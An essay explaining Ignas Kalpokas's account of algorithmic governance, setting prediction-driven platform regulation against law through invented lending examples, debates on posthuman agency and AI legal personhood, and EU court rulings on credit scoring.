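# Ignas Kalpokas on Law and Automated Decision-Making

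## Who Ignas Kalpokas is and what he means by algorithmic governance

Ignas Kalpokas is a Lithuanian political and media theorist who writes about how digital technology affects politics, public debate and law. In *Algorithmic Governance* (2019), he argues that data-driven software now regulates everyday life alongside law, but works differently. He uses the term "algorithmic governance" for systems that steer people's conduct by collecting data, predicting behaviour and arranging the available choices accordingly. A video site that lines up the next clip governs in this sense, and so does a delivery platform that decides which courier gets the next order.

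Kalpokas's background is in political communication and media theory, not legal practice. He received his doctorate in 2015 and became an associate professor at Vytautas Magnus University in Kaunas in 2019. Much of his research deals with fake news and information warfare, the subject of *A Political Theory of Post-Truth* (2019). In *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman* (2021), he wrote again about life with digital technology. He wrote his books closest to regulation, *Deepfakes* (2022), *Regulating the Metaverse* (2023) and *Societies at an AI Crossroads* (2025), with Julija Kalpokienė, an attorney who works on commercial, data protection and technology law.

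Kalpokas wrote about the state before he turned to platforms. His doctoral thesis, *The question of ordering* (2016), became the book *Creativity and Limitation in Political Communities*, published in 2017 with a 2018 copyright date. In it he combines Benedict Spinoza, who looked for equilibrium in communal life, with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who thought politics had no ultimate foundation. Kalpokas describes political order as a process that never finishes and treats the state and sovereignty as effects of law and politics. A theorist with this view has a reason to look for order wherever people are making it, including in software that no parliament has approved.

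### The thesis of the 2019 book

*Algorithmic Governance* is a 120-page book that Palgrave published in October 2019. In it, Kalpokas describes techniques that range from mild to hard. A nudge, at the mild end, changes how choices are presented to make one of them more likely without forbidding the others, as when a box on a form comes already ticked. At the hard end, the digital architecture determines what the user can do, as when a form cannot be sent without a telephone number. Kalpokas compares these techniques with law and concludes that they amount to a new and distinct form of governance. He links this change to a wider move away from anthropocentrism, the view that humans are separate from the rest of the world and stand above it.

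Much of the book concerns ordinary life, which may surprise readers who expect the "politics and law" of its subtitle. Žekevičius (2021) notes this in *Posthumanistinis etiudas apie algoritminį valdymą*, a review in Lithuanian, and explains that, for Kalpokas, law mostly deals with the essential interactions and conditions of life, whereas algorithmic governance acts on life's details and on where people direct their attention. Žekevičius also notes that "algorithmic governance" is the term used in the English-language literature, while French writers use *gouvernementalité algorithmique* and other scholars prefer "algorithmic regulation" or "surveillance capitalism" for much the same field.

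Kalpokas wrote the book three years before the release of ChatGPT and well before the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so his evidence does not include generative AI or any law made specifically for AI. The systems he considered sort, rank, score and recommend.

### From activity to prediction

Kalpokas's argument starts with datafication, the turning of everyday activity into data that can be stored, analysed and sold. The *Internet Policy Review* article *Datafication* distinguishes the quantification of life itself, which is new and very often done for economic gain, from the much older habit of recording information. Kalpokas (2019), in *Data*, the second chapter of his book, stresses that datafication has reached the body and the home as well as public life. A fitness band turns sleep into data, and a smart speaker does the same for a family's daily schedule.

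People supply most of this data without meaning to. In the introduction to *Algorithmic Governance*, Kalpokas quotes the media scholars Mark Andrejevic and Mark Burdon: "we generate more than we participate". Someone who posts a holiday photograph chooses to share the picture, but also shares the time, the place and the make of the phone, which may be worth more to the platform than the picture. Kalpokas attributes the growth of this data to five developments, a list he takes from Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson: abundant data from sensors, algorithms that find patterns in it, networks that carry it cheaply, cloud storage, and faster hardware.

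An invented example shows how the later steps work. Suppose an online lender finds a correlation in its past loans between applying after midnight and repaying less often. The cause might be shift work, illness or panic about a bill, but nobody at the company knows it or needs to know it to use the correlation. When the next application comes in at one in the morning, the lender's software predicts a higher risk of default. It then raises the interest rate or leaves the cheapest loan off the page, and the applicant chooses from what remains.

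Kalpokas puts this logic in general terms when he says that algorithmic governance tackles problems through "their effects rather than their causation", a phrase he credits to the political theorist David Chandler. Those who govern in this way collect as much data as possible, look for robust correlations, and use them to derive predictions and courses of action. The Algorithmic Governance Research Network, which interviewed Kalpokas for a podcast in 2021, dropped the attribution when it reproduced the passage, replacing Chandler's name with an ellipsis. Žekevičius complains more generally that it is often hard to tell Kalpokas's position from those of the many writers he quotes.

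Christian Fuchs, answering Chandler in *Beyond Big Data Capitalism, Towards Dialectical Digital Modernity* (2019), denies that big data brings a new way of knowing. He sees in it instrumental reason, the old habit of treating everything as a means, together with a faith in digital fixes. The claim that predictions replace causes is also too strong if it means that operators have lost all interest in cause and effect. The lender can set a price without knowing why midnight applicants default, but a company that wants to change behaviour must find out whether its changes work. Platforms routinely do this by showing two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups and comparing the results, which is a causal test. The claim holds best for the reasons behind people's conduct, which operators can ignore.

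Kalpokas then writes that people become generators of data, and that "the data footprint is all that matters and is taken for the person". In the lending case, the applicant is a nurse with a steady income coming off a late shift, but the software has only a time stamp and whatever else is in the file. The lender's staff may know that a file is not a human being, but this doesn't help the nurse if they act only on the file.

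A loop then forms in which people are both the source of the data and the target of whatever it makes possible, an observation Kalpokas takes from Shoshana Zuboff. They produce value twice, first by supplying data that a company can use or sell, and again when they buy the product or vote for the candidate the system has shown them. Kalpokas adds a worry from the sociologist Steffen Mau that if every step people take feeds an evaluation, they lose the freedom to act independently of the expectations behind it, as when the nurse who learns about the midnight rule applies at noon instead.

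### Lessig on code and Deleuze on control

Two older ideas underlie Kalpokas's vocabulary. One is "code is law", the slogan of the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, a short essay for *Harvard Magazine*, Lessig (2000) argued that code was the internet age's regulator, and that people obsessed with government could not see it. By code he meant the software and hardware that set the terms of life online. The internet's basic protocols moved data without checking what it was or who had sent it, which made it hard for governments to censor speech. Lessig wrote that this design had in effect coded the First Amendment into the network.

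Lessig did not think this freedom was safe, because code can change. He gave the example of a website open only to adults. One kind of digital certificate would confirm only that the visitor is an adult, while another would also reveal the visitor's name, address and citizenship. Both would keep children out, but only the first would protect privacy. Which design prevails depends on programmers and their incentives, so Lessig wanted constitutional values to check the products of the market as they check acts of Congress. He warned that if government stands aside, private interests will take its place.

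Kalpokas calls his chapter on law *The Code That Is Law*, and he takes from Lessig the idea that people's actions must fit what the software makes possible or easy. He adds prediction to this idea. Every visitor to Lessig's adult website meets the same gate, but with prediction, a borrower at midnight sees a different page from a borrower at noon. Lessig's insistence that people choose what the code does is less prominent in the 2019 book but returns in Kalpokas's later work. "AI is always a decision", he says in Vytautas Magnus University's *A Book About Societies at AI Crossroads*, announcing his 2025 book with Kalpokienė, in which the two reject the idea that progress is inevitable.

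The other idea comes from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. His *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990) starts from Michel Foucault's account of discipline, a form of power that worked through enclosed places and flourished in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A person went from the family to school, then to the barracks and the factory, perhaps to hospital or prison, and began again in each place under its rules. Deleuze thought these institutions were in terminal crisis and that control was replacing them. He compared an enclosure to a mould, which gives a fixed shape, and control to a cast that keeps changing from one moment to the next. In a society of control, people are never finished with anything. Continuous assessment replaces the school examination, for example, and pay that varies with individual merit replaces the factory wage.

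Deleuze's best-known illustration, borrowed from Félix Guattari, is a city in which residents open barriers with an electronic card that does not work on some days or at some hours. The barrier matters less than the computer that tracks where everyone is. Deleuze also coined the word "dividuals" for the people in such a system, which represents them as bundles of codes and samples, no longer as whole individuals within a mass. Kalpokas's idea of the data footprint is closely related.

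Deleuze says little about law in the essay. He found two kinds of legal life in Kafka's *The Trial*, apparent acquittal, which belongs to discipline, and endless postponement, which belongs to control. He thought law was hesitant because society was passing from discipline to control. The essay is a sketch of a few pages, written before the web was in public use. It gave Kalpokas a contrast, but it is not evidence of how any actual platform works. Deleuze refused to say which regime was harsher, since he saw liberating and enslaving forces in both.

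### The four shifts

Žekevičius finds four shifts in the book: from public to private regulation, from discipline to control, from external power over people to power that works within them, and from anthropocentrism to posthumanism.

Taxis illustrate the move from public to private regulation. A city council that wants reliable drivers passes a by-law, publishes it and sends out inspectors. A ride-hailing company can set a minimum customer rating and remove drivers who fall below it, without a vote or a public notice. Kalpokas connects this with the platform economy, in which firms provide services, or bring buyers and sellers together, in exchange for data. Kalpokas (2019), in *Introduction*, says that the logic of this economy cannot be confined to business and spreads to the governance of everyday life, because more and more of that life takes place on platforms. Governments still have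 a role, however. Tereza Østbø Kuldova, who conducted the 2021 podcast interview, gives the handling of the covid-19 pandemic as an example of algorithmic governance, in which governments issued and withdrew rules based on real-time data and models. Kalpokas leaves room for her example, since "hybrid governance" is among the keywords of his chapter on rights and legitimacy, *Dis-imagining Rights, Legitimacy, and the Foundations of Politics*.

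A motorist's experience can illustrate the shift from discipline to control. She takes a driving test once, and afterwards she faces the law only when a camera or police officer catches her speeding. Then she accepts an insurance policy that comes with a phone app. The app scores her driving by recording each hard stop and late-night journey, and her premium changes with the score. This assessment continues for as long as she has the policy. Discipline and control can overlap, as when Kalpokas writes that platforms use data to "more efficiently discipline both users and providers".

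Power that works from within relies on pleasure. A library that fines borrowers for late returns acts on them from outside, in a way they dislike. A viewer who stays up watching a video feed does so because the next clip will probably please him, and he feels that the decision is his own. Kalpokas writes that this kind of regulation aims at an "intuitive choice pattern" which people are "either known or made to associate with pleasure". An operator that only knows what the viewer likes is serving a taste he already had, though it still directs his attention, while one that makes him like something helps shape what he wants. Evidence that operators know people's tastes doesn't show that they create them. Žekevičius considers the chapter on pleasure perhaps the strongest and most original part of the book.

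Posthumanism is a family of theories that reject anthropocentrism and treat humans as bound up with technology and nature. Critical Legal Thinking's *The Inhuman as the Human* (2024) quotes a definition from legal scholarship with two strands. One criticises Western thought, including legal thought, for taking the white, heterosexual, able-bodied man as its centre. The other, post-anthropocentrism, removes humans in general from that position. The same essay discusses whether the microbes in the human body, which people need to live, are part of the self. In *Agency and the Posthuman Shape of Law*, Kalpokas (2019) draws on the second strand, which emphasises relations and how human life is embedded in them. For example, when a driver follows a navigation app, her route depends on her wish to get home, on the software, and on other drivers' phones, which report the traffic. Kalpokas would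 locate the agency in the whole arrangement, which he calls an assemblage.

This last shift differs from the others because posthumanism is a way of describing humans and their surroundings, while the moves to private rules, constant adjustment and pleasure are claims about how people are governed that can be checked against particular companies and states. A reader could accept everything Kalpokas writes about ratings, premiums and video feeds and still hold that only the driver and the people who wrote the software can act. Kalpokas also does not think that anthropocentrism has simply gone away. In *Conclusion/Manifesto*, Kalpokas (2019) calls treating people as resources to be used with maximum efficiency "anthropocentrism gone wrong", and he proposes love as the remedy. On that reading, people in the algorithmic age still rank humans above a world of usable things, but they now treat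 humans as usable things too.

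## How governing by code and prediction differs from governing by law

Kalpokas argues that a new form of governance exists, and he bases this claim on a comparison with law, the traditional regulator. He argues that people now have so much data that they need algorithms to sort, rank and interpret it and to make decisions. In his view, this gives algorithms an unparalleled power to govern through the software's affordances, the things it makes possible or easy. He finds that algorithms differ from law in their power and pervasiveness, their opacity, the interests they serve and how they operate.

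### Four differences

Law usually leaves people able to break it. A tenant who thinks a late fee is unlawful can withhold it and wait for the landlord to sue. If she pays through an app that adds the fee to the rent and rejects smaller payments, she has to pay first and dispute the fee afterward. Kalpokas also thinks that code reaches further into daily life than law does. In the opening pages of *Algorithmic Governance*, he follows the author Jamie Susskind in expecting that people will soon be unable to escape digital platforms, because they will either have to use them or live under their constant observation. Law is everywhere too, since even buying a coffee makes a contract, but it mostly stays in the background until somebody complains, whereas a platform can change what a person sees from one minute to the next.

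Governing by code is more opaque than governing by law. Parliaments publish statutes and judges give reasons for their rulings, but a company can change how it ranks search results overnight without telling anyone. Kalpokas writes of the "surreptitious adaptation of the digital architecture of the everyday". Platforms do publish policies, but the legal scholars Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, describe these as the tip of an iceberg, with vast numbers of working norms embedded in code. A job seeker who cannot see that her results differ from her neighbour's does not know that she may have something to complain about.

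Whose interests a rule serves depends partly on who owns the system behind it. Kalpokas describes the platform economy as the monetisation of efficiency, and a platform firm answers to its owners, while legislators in a democracy answer at least sometimes to voters. COHUBICOL's *Computational legalism*, an essay from a research project on law and computing, adds that commercially driven norms usually take effect online without democratic debate or the legal processes through which people interpret and contest a rule. A courier who dislikes the formula that sets his pay can leave, but he cannot vote its designers out. Code itself doesn't cause this difference, since a tax office can run software in the public interest and a lobby can obtain a statute that serves only itself.

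William Lucy, in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* (2024), describes law as a form of communication. Lawmakers set a standard, set a penalty for breaking it and rely on people's ability to understand the standard, think about it and adjust their conduct. Lucy contrasts this with "technological management", the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's term for designing products, places and processes so that unwanted acts are impossible. Examples include a one-way barrier and a program that won't run until the user accepts its terms. A person at the barrier does not decide whether to comply. Lucy concludes that a move from law to technological management would reduce human agency.

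Lucy's contrast is sharper than Kalpokas needs, since the techniques Kalpokas discusses include mild nudges. Lucy points out that technological management is very old, with examples that include fences and safes. If algorithmic governance is new and distinct, its novelty must therefore come from its scale and its use of prediction.

### Personalisation and pleasure

Personalisation means using predictions about people to decide what they see, what they are offered or what they may do. In *'Hypernudge'*, a source for Kalpokas's chapter on nudging, Karen Yeung (2016) treats big data as a way of regulating by design. She distinguishes automated decision-making systems from algorithmic techniques that guide a person's own decision. In automated decision-making, a computer system decides with little or no human judgement in the individual case, such as when it instantly refuses someone credit.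 A list of recommended films is guidance because the viewer still chooses which one to watch.

Pleasure matters most when the person still makes the choice. A meal-delivery app, for example, uses a customer's past orders to estimate how likely he is to buy each dish. It puts a profitable dish that he will probably like at the top of the screen, with a good photograph, and places cheaper dishes two screens down. He can order with a single tap, and the company adds a free dessert. He does what the company planned without receiving a command, and he enjoys his dinner.

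Kalpokas (2019), in *Personalisation, Emotion, and Nudging*, complains that studies of algorithmic governance neglect the role of pleasure. Companies compete constantly for attention, so a company that bores its users loses them and can no longer steer them. It must therefore please users to have power over them. Kalpokas also says that whoever arranges the options (the "choice architect") can stack them so that people "simply cannot fail to choose the option intended by the choice architect".

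The claim that people cannot fail to choose the intended option is too strong for most nudges. The diner can close the app and cook at home. A company also doesn't need certainty to benefit. If a new layout raises orders from 100 to 120 among a thousand users, it has paid for itself, although 880 people still bought nothing. When people cannot choose otherwise, the operator has removed the alternatives, and the arrangement belongs at the hard end of Kalpokas's range.

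Two years later he described the same process in terms of beta testing, in which a company gives users a nearly finished program so that they can find its faults. Kalpokas (2021) writes in *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman* that personalisation ultimately means that users have their environments "pre-tested in advance by data-based models of themselves". In the delivery app, the model of the diner has in effect scrolled through several menus before he opens the first one, so the menu he finds looks as if he had tested it himself. Some digital optimists look forward to having a data double do all the trying and matching for its owner, but Kalpokas uses the idea critically.

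The double draws on more than one person's data because, as Kalpokas points out, knowledge of an individual user depends on knowledge of many other users and on the correlations between them. He contrasts this with television, whose advertisers bought audiences in bulk. Online advertisers can target particular people, often through automated auctions, but they choose them by comparing them with many others. The company has therefore tested in advance an environment for somebody like the diner, and the prediction can miss whatever sets him apart.

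Kalpokas had already applied the idea of pleasure to politics. In *Affective Encounters of the Algorithmic Kind*, Kalpokas (2019) sees a broader posthuman turn in politics behind fake news and "post-truth", the condition in which a political claim can succeed regardless of its accuracy. The paper's title pairs post-truth with "posthuman pleasure". In *Joy to the World*, Kalpokas (2020) argues that post-truth pleases people partly because accuracy places no limit on it and partly because big data analysis can show what will please them. A campaign that knows which story a group of voters would enjoy can supply it, and the voters pass it on because they like it, without being given an order they could resist.

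*The Post-Choice Society* (2025) places this in a longer history of capitalism. Choice was once thought to drive the economy, but work in psychology and economics recast it as a problem of "friction" or "overload", which predictive algorithms are offered to solve. On this account, a diner may be glad that an app has spared him from considering forty other dishes. The article warns that democracy may suffer as prediction displaces choice in government as well as in shopping and social media.

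### An invented loan

We can learn little from pleasure about the people a system turns away, and they have the most reason to compare it with law. In an invented example, a public rule caps monthly loan repayments at 40% of a borrower's income. Ona earns 1,500 euros a month, so her limit is 600 euros. She wants a loan with monthly repayments of 550 euros, which the rule allows. The lender refuses her because its model predicts a 9% risk that she will default, and the lender accepts nobody above 8%. Petras has the same income and asks for a loan with the same repayments. His predicted risk is 5%, so he gets the loan.

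Ona and Petras could look up the cap and do the sum before applying, but they could not work out the score. Petras is unlikely to ask about it, but he knows no more about it than Ona does.

An applicant can also work out from the cap what she needs to change. If the repayments on Ona's loan came to 650 euros, or 43% of her income, she could borrow less or spread the loan over more years until the repayments fell below 600 euros. She can't work this out from the score, which might depend on how long she has lived at her address, or on how people with similar records behaved before she applied. If the lender moved its cut-off to 10% next month, it would accept her even though she had changed nothing.

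If the lender had left Ona's regular overtime out of her income when it applied the cap, a regulator or a court could decide whether overtime counts, and the decision would help later applicants too. She can also challenge the score by correcting a wrong entry in her file, if she finds out about it, and European courts have begun to rule on what else people may demand when a credit score decides their case. But she cannot disprove a 9% risk as she could disprove an accusation. If the model is accurate for people with records like hers, about nine in a hundred of them default, and the figure would still be correct if Ona were one of the 91 who do not. Because the lender refuses her, she never gets the chance to show that she would repay.

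This doesn't mean that code has replaced law. The cap limits what lenders may offer, but it never entitled Ona to a loan. Before anyone used a model, a bank clerk could have refused her on a hunch and explained it no better. Prediction changes how lenders make the decisions that the rule leaves to them. She could have tried another branch, where a different clerk might have said yes, but if several lenders buy their scores from one supplier, they may all refuse her for the same undisclosed reason.

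### Rules in code and predictions from data

Mireille Hildebrandt's *Code-Driven Law* (2020) offers a way to distinguish the two parts of the lender's refusal, the 8% cut-off and the 9% score. Code-driven law consists of legal norms or policies that a legislature, a public authority or a party to a contract has written as computer code. Data-driven law relies on analysing data, for example to predict how a court will rule. The two can work together. Hildebrandt imagines a car that detects fatigue or risky driving, and a "smart contract" (an agreement written as software that carries out its own terms) that then raises the driver's insurance premium. The system infers the risk from data, but somebody wrote the threshold into the code beforehand.

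A prediction need not lead to an automated decision. Hildebrandt gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will reoffend. Its makers tested 137 features of past cases and found seven that correlated strongly with reoffending. Judges and prosecutors receive a score and remain fully responsible for their decisions about parole or detention, though Hildebrandt warns that the software's apparent objectivity may sway them.

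The same division applies to a lender's credit policy, though the policy is not law. The lender could easily publish its 8% cut-off, which would be the same for everyone. Publishing how the score works would be harder and might help Ona less, since a long list of statistical weights wouldn't necessarily tell her what to change. Kalpokas's term "opacity" therefore covers both a company's secrecy about its rules and the difficulty of explaining a model even to someone who can inspect it.

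Personalisation needs the same care. Introducing her interview with Kalpokas on the Algorithmic Governance Research Network's *Black Box* podcast, Tereza Østbø Kuldova spoke of "law that is personalized – much like a targeted commercial", which she marked as her own view. In the loan case, this description fits only the scores, because Ona and Petras face the same cut-off. Kalpokas's single category of algorithmic governance can obscure the difference between the two, but it does match Ona's experience, since she receives one refusal and has no way to see that it combines a score and a cut-off.

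Hildebrandt's concern about code-driven law applies even when no prediction is involved. Words can be read in more than one way, so the parties to a legal dispute can argue about what they mean, and under the rule of law an independent court makes the final decision. Code has to be exact, so whoever writes the cap into an application form must decide in advance what counts as income. If the form excludes overtime, the programmer has settled the question that Ona wanted to bring before a court. In Hildebrandt's account, code-driven law is enacted, interpreted and applied in a single step. She asks what happens when people must describe their lives in terms they don't recognise, or may appeal only on grounds that the system can process. When a case arises that the code wasn't written to handle, she argues, people must be able to challenge the result with open-ended legal concepts such as good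 faith and unreasonableness.

### The "death of law" and how general law ever was

Kalpokas presents algorithmic governance as a challenge to law. Lucy went further in 2022 and predicted the "death of law". As Ződi and Bódig summarise his argument, modern law treats the people subject to it as identical abstract beings, judges them by general standards and accepts only a limited range of excuses. Technological management has none of these features, and Lucy expects the law built around them to become obsolete.

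Ződi and Bódig call the expectation of such a takeover "premature at best". Lucy's article prompted theirs, though they do not present it as a reply to his thesis. They accept that law is changing in important ways, but think he and other writers on code compare code with only one part of law. The picture of law as general standards, free choice and later argument in court fits contract, property, crime and negligence. Modern states also produce a large amount of what Ződi and Bódig call compliance regulation, which specifies in detail what people and companies must do, often step by step. A building's owner has to use much more judgement to meet a duty not to injure others carelessly than to meet a duty to install a fire alarm of a certain specification. Compliance rules spread widely in the 1960s and 1970s, and many are easy to turn into checklists and then into software. The 40% cap in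 Ona's case is close to this type. It gives lenders a figure that a machine can check, and affects borrowers only through what lenders do.

Modern law is not always general either. Ződi and Bódig cite the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's rules for the largest platforms, which by their count applied in practice to 22 services belonging to six companies. Regulators monitor these companies, talk to them and adjust the requirements, so the law becomes "bespoke". Before modern legal systems developed, rank often determined a person's rights. General law is thus a feature of some fields in some periods, and Kalpokas's comparison with platforms would be fairer if it included building inspectors as well as judges.

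The two sides also disagree about whether code removes people from governing. In Brownsword's example, a golf club that used to fine golfers for driving on the grass now has carts that cannot leave the path, so it no longer needs golfers to follow a rule. Ződi and Bódig answer that the guidance has moved to the people who design, own and set the carts, and that lawmakers can still regulate those people. Lucy accepts that designers matter for now but suspects machine learning may reduce even their role. In early 2025, Ződi and Bódig called that a hypothetical at best. Their answer to Brownsword is convincing for the cart, since someone chose the path. It is less complete for Ona, because the lender's staff chose the cut-off but may be unable to say why her score is 9%. Ződi and Bódig deliberately leave predictive technologies aside, so they correct the contrast between law and code but do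 not settle the one between law and prediction.

Law's transparency also has limits. Lucy lists requirements that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set for law, among them that rules be public, clear and reasonably constant and that officials enforce them as written. Legal systems meet these requirements to different degrees, and many people could not explain the tax or benefit rules they live under. Kalpokas's point about opacity is therefore sounder if it concerns what people can find out and challenge when they need to, rather than what they already know. Legislators can give platform users some of that protection. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and run a complaints procedure. But as Ződi and Bódig point out, it lets platforms decide how far freedom of expression extends under their own rules, so a user who demands a reason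 may get one based on a standard the company wrote.

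## Who acts and who answers when people and machines decide together

In a refusal like Ona's, the lender's staff chose the cut-off, a model produced the score, and thousands of earlier borrowers supplied the records it was based on. In "Agency and the Posthuman Shape of Law", a chapter of *Algorithmic Governance*, Kalpokas considers who is acting in such cases.

Kalpokas places agency in assemblages, working combinations of people, code and devices. He thinks data and design now shape human lives too much for humans to still claim a privileged place as agents, but he does not think algorithms have become the "unconditional masters" of human life. A credit model, for instance, depends on data that people produce, and it affects applicants only once a lender decides to use it.

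Žekevičius thinks the book's greatest epistemological strength is that Kalpokas avoids both extremes. But someone could avoid both and still hold that only people act, so Kalpokas also needs the claim that people and their tools make each other what they are. Suppose a borrower keeps an old credit card open because she has heard that it helps her score, and her lender later trains a new model on records that include this habit. Influence runs both ways here, since the old model has changed the borrower and she has changed the new one, but whether borrower and model together count as an agent depends on how we define "agent".

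### From "assemblage" to "agglomeration"

Two years later, in *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman*, Kalpokas gave up the word "assemblage", which posthumanist scholars typically use. He objects that it "still carries too much intentionality", since an assemblage needs somebody to assemble it, or at least to intend to. He prefers "agglomeration", which leaves more room for elements that come together spontaneously and shape one another.

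Kalpokas calls agglomerations complex because each element shapes, and is shaped by, at least one other. He calls them hybrid because they combine very different kinds of elements, including humans, code, data, devices, networks and the signals that travel through them, the natural environment, and mental constructs such as ideas and identities. His article on such agglomerations, *Towards an affective philosophy of the digital* (2021), starts from Spinoza, whom he had used in his doctoral thesis. Spinoza denied that humans form a separate kingdom within nature.

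Kalpokas wrote parts of the 2021 book in a small Lithuanian village during the first coronavirus lockdown. He was trying to teach online while looking after three small children whose school and nursery had closed, and he depended on his devices and internet connection for work and even for food. A virus, a government order, a network and three children together determined what he could do on a given morning, an unplanned combination that the word "agglomeration" describes well.

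The word suits a credit check less well, since one company designed the score, another bought it, and somebody wrote the contract between them. Kalpokas could answer that his list of mental constructs includes intentions, but his new word still draws attention away from planning, and people a lender has turned down have good reason to ask who planned what. The title of a later chapter, "Unsustainable Anthropocentrism: Are We Now Posthuman by Design?", returns to design, though only as a question. The chapter opens Kalpokas and Kalpokienė's *Intelligent and Autonomous* (2023), a collection on the mismatch between human values and the values inherent in a technological world.

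### Legal persons and authors

In the passages where he comes closest to the question, Kalpokas does not conclude that software's share in agency should make it a legal subject, able to hold rights and duties as a person or a company does. He does not reject legal personhood for AI there either. In his summary of the 2019 chapter, he writes only that his outlook "allows for multiple ways of treating nonhuman agents on par with human ones". This could mean giving software the same weight as people in explaining an event, or giving it the same standing in court, and he does not choose between the two. His 2021 definition doesn't support the legal reading either. He writes there about frost destroying the fruits of human labour, and if taking part in an agglomeration were enough to make something a legal subject, frost would be one too.

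The history of legal personhood is another reason to treat agency and legal subjecthood as separate questions. *Beyond Personhood* traces the idea from Roman law to corporations, trusts and environmental entities, and argues that personhood has served practical goals of governance rather than reflecting moral agency. A company can own a warehouse and owe taxes without anyone believing that it thinks. Legislators could therefore make an AI system a legal person while remaining thoroughly anthropocentric, or accept everything Kalpokas writes about agency and still refuse to grant the system personhood.

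According to *Tool or Colleague*, an essay that opposes personhood for AI, the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics listed solutions to consider, including a specific legal status for robots in the long run. Brensing (2026), in *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument*, argues for a limited version of legal personhood for AI. He believes that autonomous systems create "responsibility gaps", in which existing law cannot satisfactorily attribute an action to developers, operators or users. He proposes to close these gaps with a two-tier corporate structure through which AI systems would operate. His argument doesn't require the systems to be conscious.

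In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) weighs practical reasons for personhood, such as accountability and administrative efficiency, and inherent ones, such as moral worth and autonomy. He finds neither kind sufficient yet, though he thinks more autonomous technology may lead lawyers to reconsider. Brensing's proposal also faces a financial difficulty, because an AI system with its own legal personality but few assets could be held liable without being able to pay compensation. A legislature could require the system to hold capital or insurance, but it could also impose that requirement on the company that runs the system.

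Courts have already had to decide whether a machine can be an author. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė discuss AI and art in *Creative Encounters of a Posthuman Kind* (2023), an article whose subtitle calls the law "anthropocentric". This is a criticism of the law's starting point and does not by itself imply that machines should hold copyright.

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, made that further claim. As The IPKat's *Is authorship inherently anthropocentric* (2026) explains, he asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as sole author and himself as owner. The Office refused, holding that copyright protects only what humans create. A federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025 and, as IAI's *Big Tech is wrong* reports, called human authorship "a bedrock requirement". In March 2026 the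 Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasons.

The appeals judges noted that the Copyright Act assumes an author can own property, has a lifetime used to calculate how long the copyright lasts, may leave heirs, and can sign a transfer. None of this applies to a machine, no matter how much of a picture it produces. The Act also treats an employer as the author of what employees create as part of their jobs, so the legal author is not always the person who made the work.

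Kalpokas's account of agency does not fit Thaler's claim either. If agency lies in combinations, the Creativity Machine could not have been the sole author, since Thaler developed it and set it to work. His application kept the idea of a solitary creator but gave that role to a computer. The appeals court left room for combinations, since people may still hold copyright in works they make with AI. Kalpokienė has since proposed ways for regulation to encourage human creativity in *Teisė, žmonių kūrybiškumas ir generatyvinis dirbtinis intelektas* (2024), a book on law, human creativity and generative AI. Her proposals are not evidence of Kalpokas's views.

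### Contribution and responsibility

Someone harmed by a decision may want compensation, an explanation, or an end to the practice. A description of shared agency lists the contributors to the decision but doesn't identify which of them owes her anything. The earlier borrowers whose records were used to calculate Ona's score contributed to the decision to refuse her a loan, but nobody thinks they should answer for it.

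People can also be responsible for harm they did not directly cause. When a delivery driver hits a parked car, his employer may have to pay even though she was at home asleep. Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė (2015), in *Liability for damages caused by artificial intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI, which they treat as a tool. They consider vicarious liability, under which one party is responsible for another's conduct, and strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove fault. Both depend on a person's role. The employer pays because she runs the business the driver was working for.

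A posthumanist can accept this distinction and reply that we must identify the contributors before dividing duties among them. An investigator who looks only for the individual who decided may hear from the clerk that she could not override the system, from her manager that he relied on the score, and from the scoring company that it only supplied a number, and all three may be telling the truth. A description of the whole arrangement would show how their work fitted together and where a change would have altered the result.

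This need not merge the contributors into one. In *Lively Agency*, Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos (2015) uses assemblage theory to rethink agency, law and responsibility together, describing each body as connected to others but also withdrawn from them. On this view, a company in an assemblage is still a separate company with its own address and bank account. *The Monstrous Posthuman* makes a more ambitious proposal, to ground legal subjectivity in vulnerability, interdependence and distributed agency, but it still advises reforming the law slowly and cautiously.

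The posthumanist reply is convincing as advice to investigators, but judges still need a rule for choosing among the contributors. They might look for whoever controlled the system, profited from it or could best explain it, but they cannot determine which of these criteria to use from a description of the assemblage.

### Two rulings on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced this problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the figure to banks and other businesses. A lender refused an applicant, known in the case as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

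The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that if a third party "draws strongly" on such a score to enter into, carry out or end a contract, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

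An agency in this position needs one of the justifications the GDPR allows, such as explicit consent. The person concerned must have safeguards, including a chance to contest the decision. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If they had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the figure.

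In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the same court ruled in February 2025 on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to CK's data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The company might meet its duty by telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

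A company can give this kind of explanation without fully understanding its model, because it can change one entry, rerun the calculation and report the difference. Ona might learn that two more years at her address would have brought her below the 8% cut-off, but she still wouldn't know whether her address should count at all.

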